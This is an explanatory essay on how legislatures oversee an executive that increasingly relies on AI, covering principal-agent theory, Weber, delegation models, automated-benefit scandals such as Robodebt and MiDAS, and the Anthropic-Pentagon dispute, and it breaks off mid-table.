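# Legislative Oversight of an Executive That Runs on AI

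## What is legislative oversight, and why does it depend on information?

Legislative oversight is the work a legislature does to learn how the executive carries out the law and spends public money, and to correct it where it goes wrong. The executive here means the head of government and the ministries and agencies below, such as tax offices, armies, benefit agencies and regulators. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) defines the American version as the review, monitoring and supervision of federal agencies, programmes, activities and policy implementation. Agencies now do part of their analysis and administration with AI systems. Whether the legislature's older oversight powers still work on such an executive depends a good deal on how they worked on human officials.

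Congress first wrote oversight into a public law in the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946. It told its standing committees (permanent committees, each with a fixed subject) to exercise "continuous watchfulness of the execution by the administrative agencies concerned of any laws" in their field. To do this, the committees were to study the reports and data that the agencies sent to Congress, so they would watch the agencies largely through the agencies' own documents.

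The Act authorised professional staff for congressional committees and strengthened the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office (Congressional Research Service, 2006). That same summer, Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act, which set out how agencies make rules and how far courts may review them. *The Decision of 1946* (Postell, 2023) describes the two laws together as the foundation of the modern administrative state.

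Congressional oversight is much older than the statute. In November 1791 a coalition of American Indian tribes defeated a US force under General Arthur St. Clair, and the House of Representatives set up a special committee to find out why. The committee asked for testimony from St. Clair and the Secretary of War, and for the administration's papers. President Washington consulted his cabinet and concluded that he should hand over the papers that the public good permitted and refuse any whose disclosure would harm the public. In this case he cooperated. The Congressional Research Service draws two precedents from the episode, both still in use. Presidents normally comply with such requests, and they claim the right to decide when they will not.

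The US Constitution has no clause on oversight. The courts have inferred the power from the power to legislate. *The General Principles of Congressional Oversight*, from the House Rules Committee, quotes the Supreme Court's reasoning that "a legislative body cannot legislate wisely or effectively in the absence of information".

### Principal and agent

Political scientists usually describe a legislature and an executive as principal and agent. A principal, such as a patient, gives a task to an agent, such as a surgeon, who has time or skill that the principal lacks. The agent also has separate interests and knows more about the job than the principal does, a gap called information asymmetry. In government, the executive knows things about its own conduct and its effects that the legislature does not.

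The theory borrowed much from the economics of insurance, which still supplies the plainest examples. An insurer does not know whether a new customer is a careful driver. This is hidden information, a fact that the agent has and the principal lacks. The insurer also cannot watch the customer drive once the policy is in force. This is hidden action, conduct that the principal cannot observe. In government, a defence ministry has hidden information when it expects a new aircraft to cost twice the figure in its budget request. Hidden action occurs when a regulator takes its yearly funding and quietly stops inspecting factories.

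To counter hidden information, a legislature needs its own experts and estimates, or a way to make the agency disclose what it knows. To counter hidden action, it needs records of what officials did and someone to inspect them. Judging officials by results alone works badly, because unemployment can fall during a badly run jobs programme and rise during a good one.

A penalty deters officials from breaking the law only if the legislature is likely enough to find out. Suppose officials gain something worth *g* to them by departing from the law, the legislature finds out with probability *p*, and they then face a penalty of *s*. Officials can expect to benefit from the departure whenever *g* is greater than *p* × *s*. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 100, the legislature has to catch at least one departure in ten to deter it. If it catches none, the size of the penalty makes no difference.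 Real governments are more complicated. American agencies answer to a president as well as to Congress, and Congress has two chambers whose members want different things.

Some evidence suggests that exposure changes what agencies do. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein (2017) collected 14,431 "infractions", or criticisms of agencies from inspectors' reports, the congressional auditor's lists of top challenges and newspaper editorials. For each, he checked whether Congress held a hearing on the subject within a year, and whether the same problem reappeared in the data the year after. Infractions that got a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur than otherwise similar ones that did not. Hearings don't directly punish anyone, but on Feinstein's theory they work through the implied threat of legislation, and committees hold them mostly where that threat is credible.

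One of his cases shows the sequence. After failures of Firestone tyres killed over a hundred people, Congress in 2000 ordered the road-safety agency to build a system for collecting data on defects by mid-2002. The agency was slow to do so, and in February 2002 a House subcommittee called in its head and criticised the delay. Nine months later the first phase of the system was complete.

The 18.5% figure may partly reflect which problems committees chose to pursue, despite the attempt to compare like with like. A problem also counts as recurring only if a critic raised it again, and critics can lose interest in a problem that hasn't been fixed. More important here, an auditor, an inspector or a journalist had already found every problem in the data, so the result shows only what Congress can do about problems it hears of.

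### Weber on expertise and official secrecy

The German sociologist Max Weber described the same gap earlier and more bluntly. In *Bureaucracy*, he wrote that a political master facing trained officials is a dilettante facing experts, and that it makes little difference whether the master is a parliament, an elected president or an absolute king. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas.

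Officials then increase their advantage over parliament by keeping what they know secret. Weber accepted that diplomacy and military administration require some secrecy, but thought officials extended it far beyond those fields to protect their own power. He expected them to resist every attempt by a parliament to gather information on its own. They prefer a poorly informed and therefore powerless parliament, at least as long as its ignorance does them no harm.

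Weber turned this into a programme of reform in "Parliament and Government in Germany", an essay of 1917–18 that appears in English in his *Political Writings*. He argued that officials' power rests on two kinds of knowledge. The first is technical expertise, gained through specialist training. The second is official information (*Dienstwissen*), the concrete facts of a case that only someone inside the apparatus can obtain. Official secrecy applies to the second kind, turning ordinary administrative facts into secrets.

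Parliament needs a different power for each kind of knowledge. To match officials' expertise, a parliamentary committee should be able to summon them and have experts cross-examine them under oath. To get the facts, it may need files, on-site inspections and sworn witnesses, and it must be able to obtain these without relying on officials' goodwill. The German parliament of the time, the Reichstag, had neither power. Weber did not want committees to hold inquiries all the time. He expected the right of inquiry to serve mainly as a threat that made heads of departments explain themselves, so that parliament seldom had to use it.

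He also wrote that a monarch without a strong parliament lacks independent sources and has to rely on the reports of some officials to check the performance of others, which makes the checking circular.

Weber was campaigning for constitutional change in the middle of a war, and his evidence is mostly a contrast between the weak Reichstag and an admiring picture of English parliamentary committees. He describes a mechanism but does not measure it. He also conceded that the remedy had limits, since senior English officials still knew more than their ministers. He thought this proper, because specialists should know the means while politicians choose the ends. He also left a large area, foreign affairs, outside public scrutiny. Senigaglia (2023), in *Max Weber and the Problematic Issue of Confidentiality in International Politics*, shows that he wanted a small body of experienced politicians,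 bound to confidentiality, to deal with it.

### The tools, and who has to cooperate

A modern legislature has more oversight tools than the Reichstag had. The table lists the main American ones. Political scientists call it police-patrol oversight when committees use these tools on their own initiative, and fire-alarm oversight when they use them after someone complains.

| Tool | What it can reveal | Who must cooperate |
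|---|---|---|
| Appropriations | What an agency plans to spend, and how it defends last year's spending | The agency, which justifies its request |
| Hearings | Officials' explanations under questioning, and outsiders' accounts of the same events | The witnesses, and the committee majority that decides to hold the hearing |
| Subpoenas | Documents and testimony that a committee has asked for and failed to get | The recipient or, if the recipient refuses, usually prosecutors or courts |
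| Audits | Whether an agency's records and results match what the law required | The agency, which has to open its records to the auditor |
| Mandated reports | Facts that a law orders an agency to compile, yearly or after a set event | The agency, which writes the report |
| Confirmations | A nominee's fitness and plans, and the current policies of the agency | The president, who nominates, and the nominee, who answers senators |

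Most of the difficulty lies in the right-hand column. Nearly every tool draws on material that the executive holds, and several rely on the executive's own description of that material. Audits come closest to an exception, because auditors can examine the records themselves. Appropriations reveal only what an agency puts in its request, but they give an agency that wants money next year a reason to answer questions now.

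Four institutions recur throughout the American material:

- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the president's budget office, which reviews what agencies ask for and controls the release of what they receive.
- The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits and investigates the executive for Congress, under the Comptroller General.
- The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates for Congress what budgets and bills will cost.
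- The Congressional Research Service answers questions on law and policy for members and committees.

### One dollar, from vote to payment

The power of the purse is the legislature's exclusive right to authorise public spending. The US Constitution forbids anyone to draw money from the Treasury without an appropriation made by law. Annual appropriations come to about $1.6 trillion in base funding, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Appropriations 101*. Suppose one of those dollars is for grants to rural clinics.

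A clinic's grant begins as an appropriation, a law that lets an agency commit public money for a stated purpose and period. Congress rarely names the individual clinic. According to GAO's *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005), the basic unit is the appropriation account, which generally corresponds to one paragraph of the act and typically covers several activities or projects. The clinic grants may therefore share a paragraph with other programmes.

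The agency cannot spend the dollar until OMB apportions the account, which means deciding when and on what terms the agency may use the money. OMB usually divides the total by quarter, but it may also divide it by project or activity. An even quarterly split would give the clinic programme 25 cents every three months. The decision is binding, and the agency may not commit more than OMB has apportioned. Protect Democracy, an American non-profit group, explains in its guide to apportionments that the Antideficiency Act, which requires this step, also forbids officials to commit money before Congress has appropriated it.

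Next the agency divides its allowance among its offices, and one of them picks a clinic and awards it the grant. The award is an obligation, a legal commitment to pay, so backing out now means breaking or ending an agreement with an outside party. The last step is the payment, called an outlay in budget documents, when the Treasury sends the clinic its dollar, sometimes long after the award.

Congress acts only at the first of these stages. The executive carries out the other three and holds the records of who decided what, and when. A committee that wants to know whether the clinic got its dollar has to obtain those records or ask the clinic. If the executive withholds the dollar, that is impoundment, which has its own body of law.

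### Presidential and parliamentary systems

In a presidential system, voters elect the president and the legislature separately, and the legislature can remove the president only by an exceptional procedure such as impeachment. Different parties often control the two branches. When they do, the legislature may be eager to investigate, but it has difficulty making the executive answer.

A parliamentary government holds office because a majority in parliament supports it, or at least tolerates it. Formally, this gives the legislature the stronger position. Ministers commonly sit in the chamber and answer questions there, and a majority that loses confidence in them can dismiss them. Weber thought this dependence forced leaders to account for themselves fully. But he also observed that most members of a parliament follow their leaders blindly while the leaders are successful. The members whose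 votes could open an inquiry belong to the governing parties, and an embarrassing inquiry would hurt them too. The opposition has good reason to investigate but normally lacks the votes. The same problem weakens parliament's control of money, because the government drafts the budget and its own majority passes it.

Senigaglia points out that Weber's answer was to give a minority of members the right of inquiry. Germany later adopted the idea. Under Article 44 of its Basic Law, a quarter of the Bundestag's members can require it to set up a committee of inquiry.

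The minority party in the U.S. Congress has weaker rights to start an inquiry than the German opposition has. Individual members cannot issue subpoenas or hold official hearings, as the Congressional Research Service points out, and the majority party controls the committees that can. When the president's party holds both chambers, Congress is in much the same position as a parliament with a loyal government majority.

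## How does AI widen the gap between what an executive and a legislature know?

Max Weber thought elected presidents and parliaments were both in a weak position because they were amateurs who depended on trained officials. Some American legal scholars now expect executive AI (the AI systems that executive agencies use to analyse, decide or act) to remove this weakness for the president but not for Congress.

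In his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) argued that the real limit on presidential power has always been practical, because one person can't follow what nearly three million employees are doing, and that AI could change that. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect Congress to gain less from AI than the executive. A president can order agencies to adopt a tool, while Congress needs agreement among members who mostly act for their parties. The executive also has many more tasks to give to AI. And AI is easier to control centrally than a large workforce, because it runs on data centres and model files that a single institution can hold. They call this a hypothesis and think deliberate policy could prevent it.

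### Better private analysis

Staff time has always limited how much of its own data an agency could study. Rozenshtein cites the Pentagon's Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse video and lets 20 people do work that once took 2,000. A benefits agency with similar help could test hundreds of versions of a new eligibility rule on its own case files and learn roughly whom each version would cut off. The legislative committee overseeing the agency would see only the version the agency proposed.

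The White House may gain even more than the agencies. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, his interview of Rozenshtein about the lecture, Goldsmith points out that presidents since Roosevelt have tried to pull decisions into the White House and have struggled to find out what the departments were doing. He has no doubt that AI will help a White House extract and analyse that information.

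Agencies also use these tools to write reports for Congress. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* lists congressional reports among the documents that defence staff now draft with AI. Congress may get its reports sooner, but an official who spends an afternoon checking a draft probably learns less about the material than one who spends weeks compiling the report, and so is less able to answer a committee's questions about it.

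### A model of delegation

Legislatures delegate work to agencies largely because agencies know more, so a better informed executive is not clearly bad for a legislature. *Delegation* (2013), a chapter in a textbook on formal models of politics, describes a trade-off between an agency's expertise and the risk that policy drifts from what the legislature intended.

A small model, simplified from work by the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, shows how the trade-off changes when the executive learns more. The result of any policy depends partly on circumstances that are hard to predict, and *V* measures how much they can vary. The legislature knows enough to correct for a share *r* of this variation, and the executive for a share *k*. The executive also aims for an outcome a distance *b* from the one the legislature wants. Losses grow with the square of the distance between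 the actual outcome and the desired one, so large errors do much more harm than small ones.

If the legislature decides for itself, it expects to lose (1 − *r*)*V*, the uncertainty it could not correct for. If it delegates, it expects to lose *b*² + (1 − *k*)*V*, because the executive makes fewer mistakes but pursues its own goal. The legislature loses less by deciding for itself only when *r* is greater than *k* − *b*²/*V*.

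Now set *V* at 4 and *b*² at 3, and let AI raise the executive's share of knowledge from 0.5 to 0.9.

| | Executive knows 0.5 | Executive knows 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of delegating | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 0.4 = 3.4 |
| Cost of deciding alone, knowing nothing | 4 | 4 |
| What the legislature must know to keep control | Nothing | More than 0.15 |

The executive's aims have not changed, but a legislature that knows nothing now lets it make the decision. The legislature does so voluntarily because this lowers its expected loss from 4 to 3.4. Of that 3.4, however, 3 comes from the executive pursuing its own aims, whereas the earlier loss came entirely from bad luck and ignorance.

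With the same numbers, a legislature can do better by keeping control even if it knows much less than the executive. If it knows only 0.2 of the uncertainty, its loss from keeping control is 3.2, which is still less than its loss from handing control to an executive that knows 0.9. The legislature will make more mistakes than the executive would, but it avoids the loss from the executive's different goal, which is large when their aims are this far apart.

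The required share depends on the other quantities. If the world becomes twice as unpredictable (*V* = 8), it rises from 0.15 to about 0.53. It also rises when the two sides want similar things, and in a parliamentary system the majority usually shares most of the government's aims. With *b*² at 0.4 instead of 3 and *V* back at 4, the majority would need a share above 0.8 before it made sense to decide for itself. The opposition, whose aims are further from the government's, would want to take the decision back at a much lower share, but it doesn't have the votes.

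The model treats delegation as all or nothing, although real statutes usually limit an agency's discretion, and it assumes that the legislature knows how far apart the two sides' aims are. It also covers only knowledge about the world, but oversight depends just as much on knowing what the executive did, and most of the scholars' other worries are about that.

### Action that is over before anyone can ask

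Rozenshtein imagines a foreign AI system probing the American power grid at 3:47 a.m. In about a second, a US military system detects the probe, picks a counterattack and launches it under authority commanders granted beforehand. Within three minutes, the counterattack has knocked out foreign air defences. A duty officer learns of the operation at 3:51, the president learns of it at breakfast, and leaders in Congress find out from CNN later that day.

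The story is invented, though Rozenshtein notes that federal cybersecurity systems already block more than a billion suspicious connection requests a year on their own. It is also less new than it sounds, because Congress has always investigated most things after they happened, beginning with St. Clair's defeat. Speed matters when nobody can reverse the result, or when one finished operation becomes the precedent for the next before Congress has discussed either. O'Keefe and colleagues see the same difficulty for judges, who cannot halt an action that is already complete.

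Even in this scenario, someone wrote the rules under which the system struck back, probably long before that night. A committee that knew about those rules could question officials about them in advance. With fast systems, a legislature therefore gains more from seeing the standing rules than from a prompt briefing afterwards.

### Fewer people who know

Congress often learns of misconduct because somebody inside the executive talks. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers, the abuses at Abu Ghraib and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures as scandals that came out only because employees or officers spoke up. They expect agencies to build AI systems that guard government secrets and therefore report nothing by default. Officials with something to hide might then prefer to give work to AI rather than to employees.

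The chance that an illegal programme is exposed depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of revealing it, whatever the others do. If fifty people know, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If five people know, it is just under 10%. In the earlier example, with a gain of 10 and a penalty of 100, deterrence required a 10% chance of discovery, so cutting the number from fifty to five would be just enough to make breaking the law worthwhile for the officials. The exact figures mean little, because people in a real office influence one another, but a smaller group generally keeps secrets better.

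Human subordinates can also refuse orders. O'Keefe and colleagues mention that the law protects employees who decline to break it, that a later president's prosecutors may charge those who comply, and that people have consciences. A refusal often leaves evidence for a committee to find, such as a resignation or an angry memo.

Some officials already connect AI with the loss of staff. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that a Pentagon official told a conference the department had lost some very good people to a programme of paid resignations. In the same remarks, the official praised the department's new AI platform, on which staff had built 100,000 AI agents in about two weeks. An agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision, and many of these may do trivial work or none. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that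 an IT manager at the Agriculture Department called it "untenable" to keep a person in the loop because cuts had left too few people to do it. He wanted the tools to do the work and report back, but with minimal privileges and constant monitoring. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection told the same event that he wanted humans kept in the loop.

Congress may also hear less from federal employees for reasons unrelated to AI. Only one in four employees believed they could report wrongdoing without retribution, according to a survey by the non-profit Partnership for Public Service that Moynihan (2026) discusses in *Federal government employees are not ok*. The Partnership ran its own survey because the government's personnel office had cancelled the official one for 2025, although the law requires it. Wagner (2026), in *OPM formally ends FEVS in favor of agency-specific surveys*, reported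 that the office formally ended the government-wide survey in November 2026 and replaced it with shorter surveys for individual agencies.

### One set of preferences across the agencies

Rozenshtein's boldest claim is that AI could act as a "cognitive proxy" for the president. The White House would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts. Agencies would run their memos and draft decisions through it to check them against his priorities, and White House staff would occasionally show him a sample of the results and correct the model. A president who today has time for perhaps twenty or thirty issues would in effect have a view on every wetlands permit and organic food label.

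The nearest real case he offers is from early 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting team, asked federal employees to describe their week's work and used an AI model to judge whether the work was essential. He later told Goldsmith that he didn't know how far the team had got.

If the proxy worked, Congress would lose information it now gets from disagreement among officials. Officials who disagree write rival memos, stall and give committees different accounts of the same decision, and a committee can learn a lot by comparing those accounts. Rozenshtein suggests that this friction, which supporters of strong presidential control regard as a defect, may be one of the main protections against tyranny.

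The proxy would also change *b* in the delegation model. Career officials often want something between what the president wants and what Congress wants. If software pulled an agency all the way to the president's position and raised *b*² from 3 to 4, delegating to an executive that knew 0.9 would cost the legislature 4.4. Deciding alone would cost at most 4, so the legislature would want its power back. By then, however, the delegation is in a statute, and Congress needs a new law to undo it, which the president can veto. (Where the president is closer to Congress than the agency was, the change helps Congress.)

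Rozenshtein argues that Congress has set harsh penalties for many offences, expecting prosecutors to ignore trivial cases. Without any change to the law, an executive that used AI to detect and pursue every case would apply it more severely than Congress intended.

Goldsmith was sceptical of much of this. He wondered how a model could learn preferences as unstable as Donald Trump's, citing a second US strike on a boat off Venezuela, which Trump later said he would not have wanted. He also argued that officials deliberating together bring up facts the president doesn't know, and doubted that the government was competent to build such a system in three to five years.

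Rozenshtein narrowed his claim, saying the proxy only had to reflect the president's wishes better than the present chain of human subordinates does. He said it would be most useful for obscure decisions that no political appointee is watching. He did not expect total control soon, but thought a model that scored every asylum application would be easy to build. He still argued that even a small increase in presidential control matters, because the presidency already overpowers Congress. This claim is much easier to believe than the lecture's version, and it may be enough to worry a legislature. Asylum, benefit and customs decisions make up a large part of what government does, and an official could tighten or loosen all of them by changing one setting.

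### Decisions nobody can explain

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) contrasts AI systems with ordinary database queries, whose logic administrators can trace step by step when a result looks odd. When an AI system recommends denying someone a benefit or opening an investigation, officials may be unable to explain or reproduce its reasoning, which makes the decision harder to audit.

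Weber's remedy, cross-examination under oath, works when an official knows the reason for a decision and would rather not disclose it. But an official who testifies that an AI system flagged the case may know nothing more. Even when both branches are equally ignorant of the reason, the executive has an advantage because it possesses the system. An agency can run the system again with a different input or examine its results over thousands of cases, and a committee can do neither without access. In national security, the system is also secret, and the law professor Ashley Deeks calls this combination of opacity and secrecy the "double black box".

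People also explain their own decisions poorly, and sometimes make up the reasons afterwards. AI leaves a committee worse off only if the human explanations the committee used to get were useful.

### Fuller records

Software can leave a better record of its decisions than people do. A caseworker who turns down a claim may leave only a form with a ticked box. A system log automatically records who or what used a system, when, with what input and what result. If an AI system turned down the claim, a good log would include the file it received, its instructions and its answer. An investigator could then submit the same claim again with one fact changed, which is impossible with the caseworker.

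This is also a reason to worry less about a presidential proxy. A minister's hint in a corridor leaves no record, but to put a president's preferences into software, somebody has to write instructions or choose training material, and a committee could demand to see both.

O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether designers could go further and build systems that update committees in real time, comply with subpoenas automatically or report wrongdoing to Congress. They pose these as research questions and describe no system that does any of them.

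For now, agencies keep such records for their own use. The Agriculture official who spoke of constant monitoring meant monitoring by the department. A better log on its own widens the gap, because it adds to what the executive knows about itself. It narrows the gap only if the legislature can obtain it and trust that it is complete.

### How far federal use had gone by late 2026

O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the most advanced AI had yet to fundamentally change how the executive works, and that government adopts software slowly and clumsily. The official figures partly support this. In April the president's budget office published an inventory of 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, of which 1,818 were in operation or in trials, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The total had risen 105% in a year by the budget office's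 comparison. Brookings, which started from a higher figure for 2024, puts the rise at 69%.

Brookings also found that nearly 60% of the uses whose stage was known were pilots or had not yet been deployed, and that five large agencies accounted for more than half of the total. It blames a shortage of specialists, cautious managers, slow procurement and a budget process that starts a year and a half before the money is available. Just under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical job ads the government has posted since 2016 mentioned AI.

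These counts are rough because agencies compile their own entries, and some listed ordinary statistical software. An entry may be a tool that three analysts tried or a chatbot that a whole department uses. Entries also vary in importance. Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, meaning the output is the principal basis for a significant decision. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, found many plans in the inventory to hand sensitive government functions to AI.

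The Defense Department, the largest user, is exempt and does not appear in it. The department had 80,000 AI users in December 2025, when it launched its GenAI.mil platform, and 1.5 million by June, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the platform had 1.7 million users by September, in a workforce of about three million. The Next Web describes the June figure as daily users, but DefenseScoop says only that 1.5 million people were using the platform, which could include many who seldom open it.

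Surveys suggest that such occasional use is common. In late 2025, 43% of public-sector employees at all levels of government used AI at least a few times a year, but only 21% used it frequently, according to Gallup polling reported by Semafor. In the private sector, the figures were 41% and about a quarter. At the State Department, an official estimated that the in-house chatbot saved its users about two hours a week, or roughly a twentieth of their working time.

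## Do inspections and complaints still work when administration is automated?

A legislature can review only a small fraction of the decisions its agencies make. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) argued that Congress made few "police patrols", in which a committee inspects a sample of agency activity, because giving outsiders the means to raise a "fire alarm" took less effort. Until the 1980s, many political scientists had looked only at how seldom Congress held formal investigations and concluded that it had lost control of the executive.

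Their argument rests on several premises:

- Members of Congress want credit from voters and groups who might support them. They earn none by inspecting an agency that is doing nothing wrong, or nothing that anybody minds.
- Patrols are costly and miss a lot. Most of the decisions a committee examines will turn out to be proper, and many improper ones will fall outside the sample.
- Alarms cover more ground, because anyone whom an agency harms badly enough has a reason to complain. Congress only has to provide the channels, such as a right to comment on draft rules, to sue, or to ask a member's office for help.
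- Other people pay for alarms. Citizens, interest groups and courts do the watching and bear most of the expense.
- Agencies depend on committees for money and legal authority, so they respond when a committee takes up a complaint.

If all of this holds, a Congress that rarely inspects anything may be behaving quite rationally.

### Later criticisms

Congress patrols more than the argument supposed. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) point out that committees devote considerable resources to monitoring agencies, and Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that Congress oversees more often and in more ways than scholars had assumed. About 58% of the committee oversight reports in Selin's data had no hearing attached, according to Knowt's *Congressional Oversight*, a set of study notes.

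More damaging objections concern what happens after someone raises an alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) note that the procedures sometimes work only if an individual legislator decides to intervene. Every member benefits from oversight no matter who does it, so each has a reason to leave it to others. Feinstein adds that committees pass over some problems because a hearing might prompt the full chamber to pass a law the committee doesn't want. Complainants may also exaggerate, and Lupia and McCubbins (1994) reworked the theory in *Learning from Oversight* to account for this. In their version, a legislator learns from an alarm only if there is some reason to believe the person raising it, such as that person having something to lose by lying.

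Even a successful alarm may achieve little. Knowt also summarises work by Ban and Hill (2025) on improper payments, federal money paid to the wrong person or in the wrong amount. The improper share of payments averaged 4% in 2005, and it typically fell by only 0.1 percentage points after a hearing. This effect is much weaker than the one Feinstein found, although he measured something different.

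Alarms also favour organised groups, such as industry associations that employ people to read draft rules. People on unemployment benefit have no such staff, and governments have often tried automation first on people who claim benefits.

### Three automated systems, and how legislators found out

Each of the following systems made or influenced decisions about tens of thousands of people, and investigators later worked out who had known what. None of the systems was much like a modern AI model.

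Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the welfare agency divided a recipient's yearly income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The agency would calculate that they had earned A$1,000 in each fortnight they were out of work, and they would have to disprove the resulting debt. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people.

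Many complaints reached the press and members' offices around the end of 2016, within months of the agency automating the checks on a large scale. The government had no majority in the Senate, which helped a committee there open an inquiry in February 2017 and recommend suspending the scheme in June. Ministers kept the scheme running until November 2019, when the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. A royal commission reported in 2023 that departmental lawyers had warned of the legal problem in 2014. A tribunal member had also ruled against such debts in 2017, but the agency did not appeal and the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so the rulings did not help other recipients.

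From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to choose which childcare-benefit claims its staff should check, and the model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials demanded full repayment, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over minor errors. Much of the harm came from officials and courts strictly applying a harsh law, so the model was only part of the cause. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

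The Dutch national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017. The rest came out only through the work of a lawyer for the parents, reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and two persistent members of parliament. One of them, Pieter Omtzigt, belonged to a governing party, which is unusual for a member pressing the government. A lawyer inside the tax authority had written in March 2017 that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but parliament did not see her memo until late 2020. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

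In October 2013, Michigan introduced MiDAS, a system to detect unemployment-benefit fraud. When records did not match, it sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty was four times the benefit. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state seized their tax refund. Michigan wrongly accused around 40,000 people, and when it later reviewed some 22,000 of the fully automated findings, 93% were wrong. Claimants' lawyers, a union lawsuit and local reporters exposed the problem in 2015. The state auditor published critical reports in 2016, and the legislature changed the penalty rules at the end of 2017.

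Complaints eventually worked in all three places, and within months in Australia. Members could learn from complaints that people were getting false debts, but not that government lawyers had objected years before, because the objections were in files the executive held.

### Noticing, tracing and telling

Complaints work as an alarm only if someone notices the harm, connects it with the system, and can report it to someone able to act. People usually notice a demand for money if they receive it. Harm is harder to notice when an AI system ranks grant applications or chooses which businesses to inspect. An applicant ranked last gets a standard rejection letter, and a shopkeeper doesn't know how often inspectors visit the shop next door.

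Tracing the harm is harder still. A person who receives one wrong letter has good reason to think it is a clerical error. Someone who sees many of these letters, such as a legal-aid lawyer, an ombudsman or a caseworker in a legislator's office, is much more likely to suspect the system.

The number of people harmed therefore matters a great deal. Suppose half of them notice, a tenth of those trace the harm to the system, and a fifth of those tell someone who can act, so that one in a hundred complains. An error that harms fifty people then produces half a complaint on average, while one that harms 400,000 produces 4,000. That many strangers are unlikely to have invented the same story, which also removes much of the worry about exaggeration.

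McCubbins and Schwartz's point that outsiders bear the burden of raising alarms still holds, and automation can make that burden heavier. Robodebt raised the number of checks from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, and left recipients to find payslips from years earlier. An agency that can accuse people at almost no cost can make more work for them than they or their lawyers can handle.

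### Suppliers as a source of alarms

As automation leaves fewer government employees who could leak information, the companies that supply the AI may become more important as witnesses. They negotiate with the government over how it may use their models, and so learn something about what it wants to do.

One such negotiation became public in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted a clause allowing all lawful uses. After months of private emails and some press coverage, Anthropic's chief executive published *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), in which he named the two contested uses and refused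 to allow either.

Amodei's statement was useful to legislators partly for its claim that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of any person's life. If that is true, a promise to use AI only lawfully would still permit a good deal of surveillance. The Pentagon's spokesman had said that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026).

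The company knew what the department wanted permission for, but as a witness it could see very little of what anyone there had done. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic cannot view the department's prompts and has no technical way to enforce its terms.

The day after the statement, the president responded by telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and forbid military contractors to do business with it. The statute he used allows a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and requires notice to congressional committees. Hegseth's letters to the committees did not describe what less intrusive measures the department had considered.

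In August 2026 the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The court cited trade associations whose members feared similar treatment. An appeals court in Washington then upheld a separate designation under a different statute (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The 2–1 majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulation (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The dissenting judge warned that any replacement supplier would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. In October Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing, and Morse thought it would probably get one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,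 2026).

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in the appeal, objects that a company embedded in military systems should not keep a private veto over lawful operations. This is a reasonable objection to a veto, but it has less force against a supplier that discloses what it was asked to permit and offers, as Anthropic did, to help the customer switch. Suppliers are still poor substitutes for a public watchdog, because they choose which disputes to publicise, have commercial reasons for the choice and answer to their owners.

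Other suppliers may well decide to keep quiet. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. MeriTalk reported that by June 2026 the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to competing companies.

### Can logs make patrols cheap?

If complaints come late and suppliers see little, a legislature has more reason to carry out its own inspections. A system log could make these much easier because it records every decision in one place and in the same format.

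An inspector has to read more cases to find a fault when faults are rare. If a share *f* of decisions is faulty and the inspector draws *n* at random, the chance that all of them are sound is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty case, this must be 5%, so when *f* is small the inspector needs to read about 3/*f* cases.

| Share of decisions that are faulty | Random cases needed | Reading time at half an hour each |
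|---|---|---|
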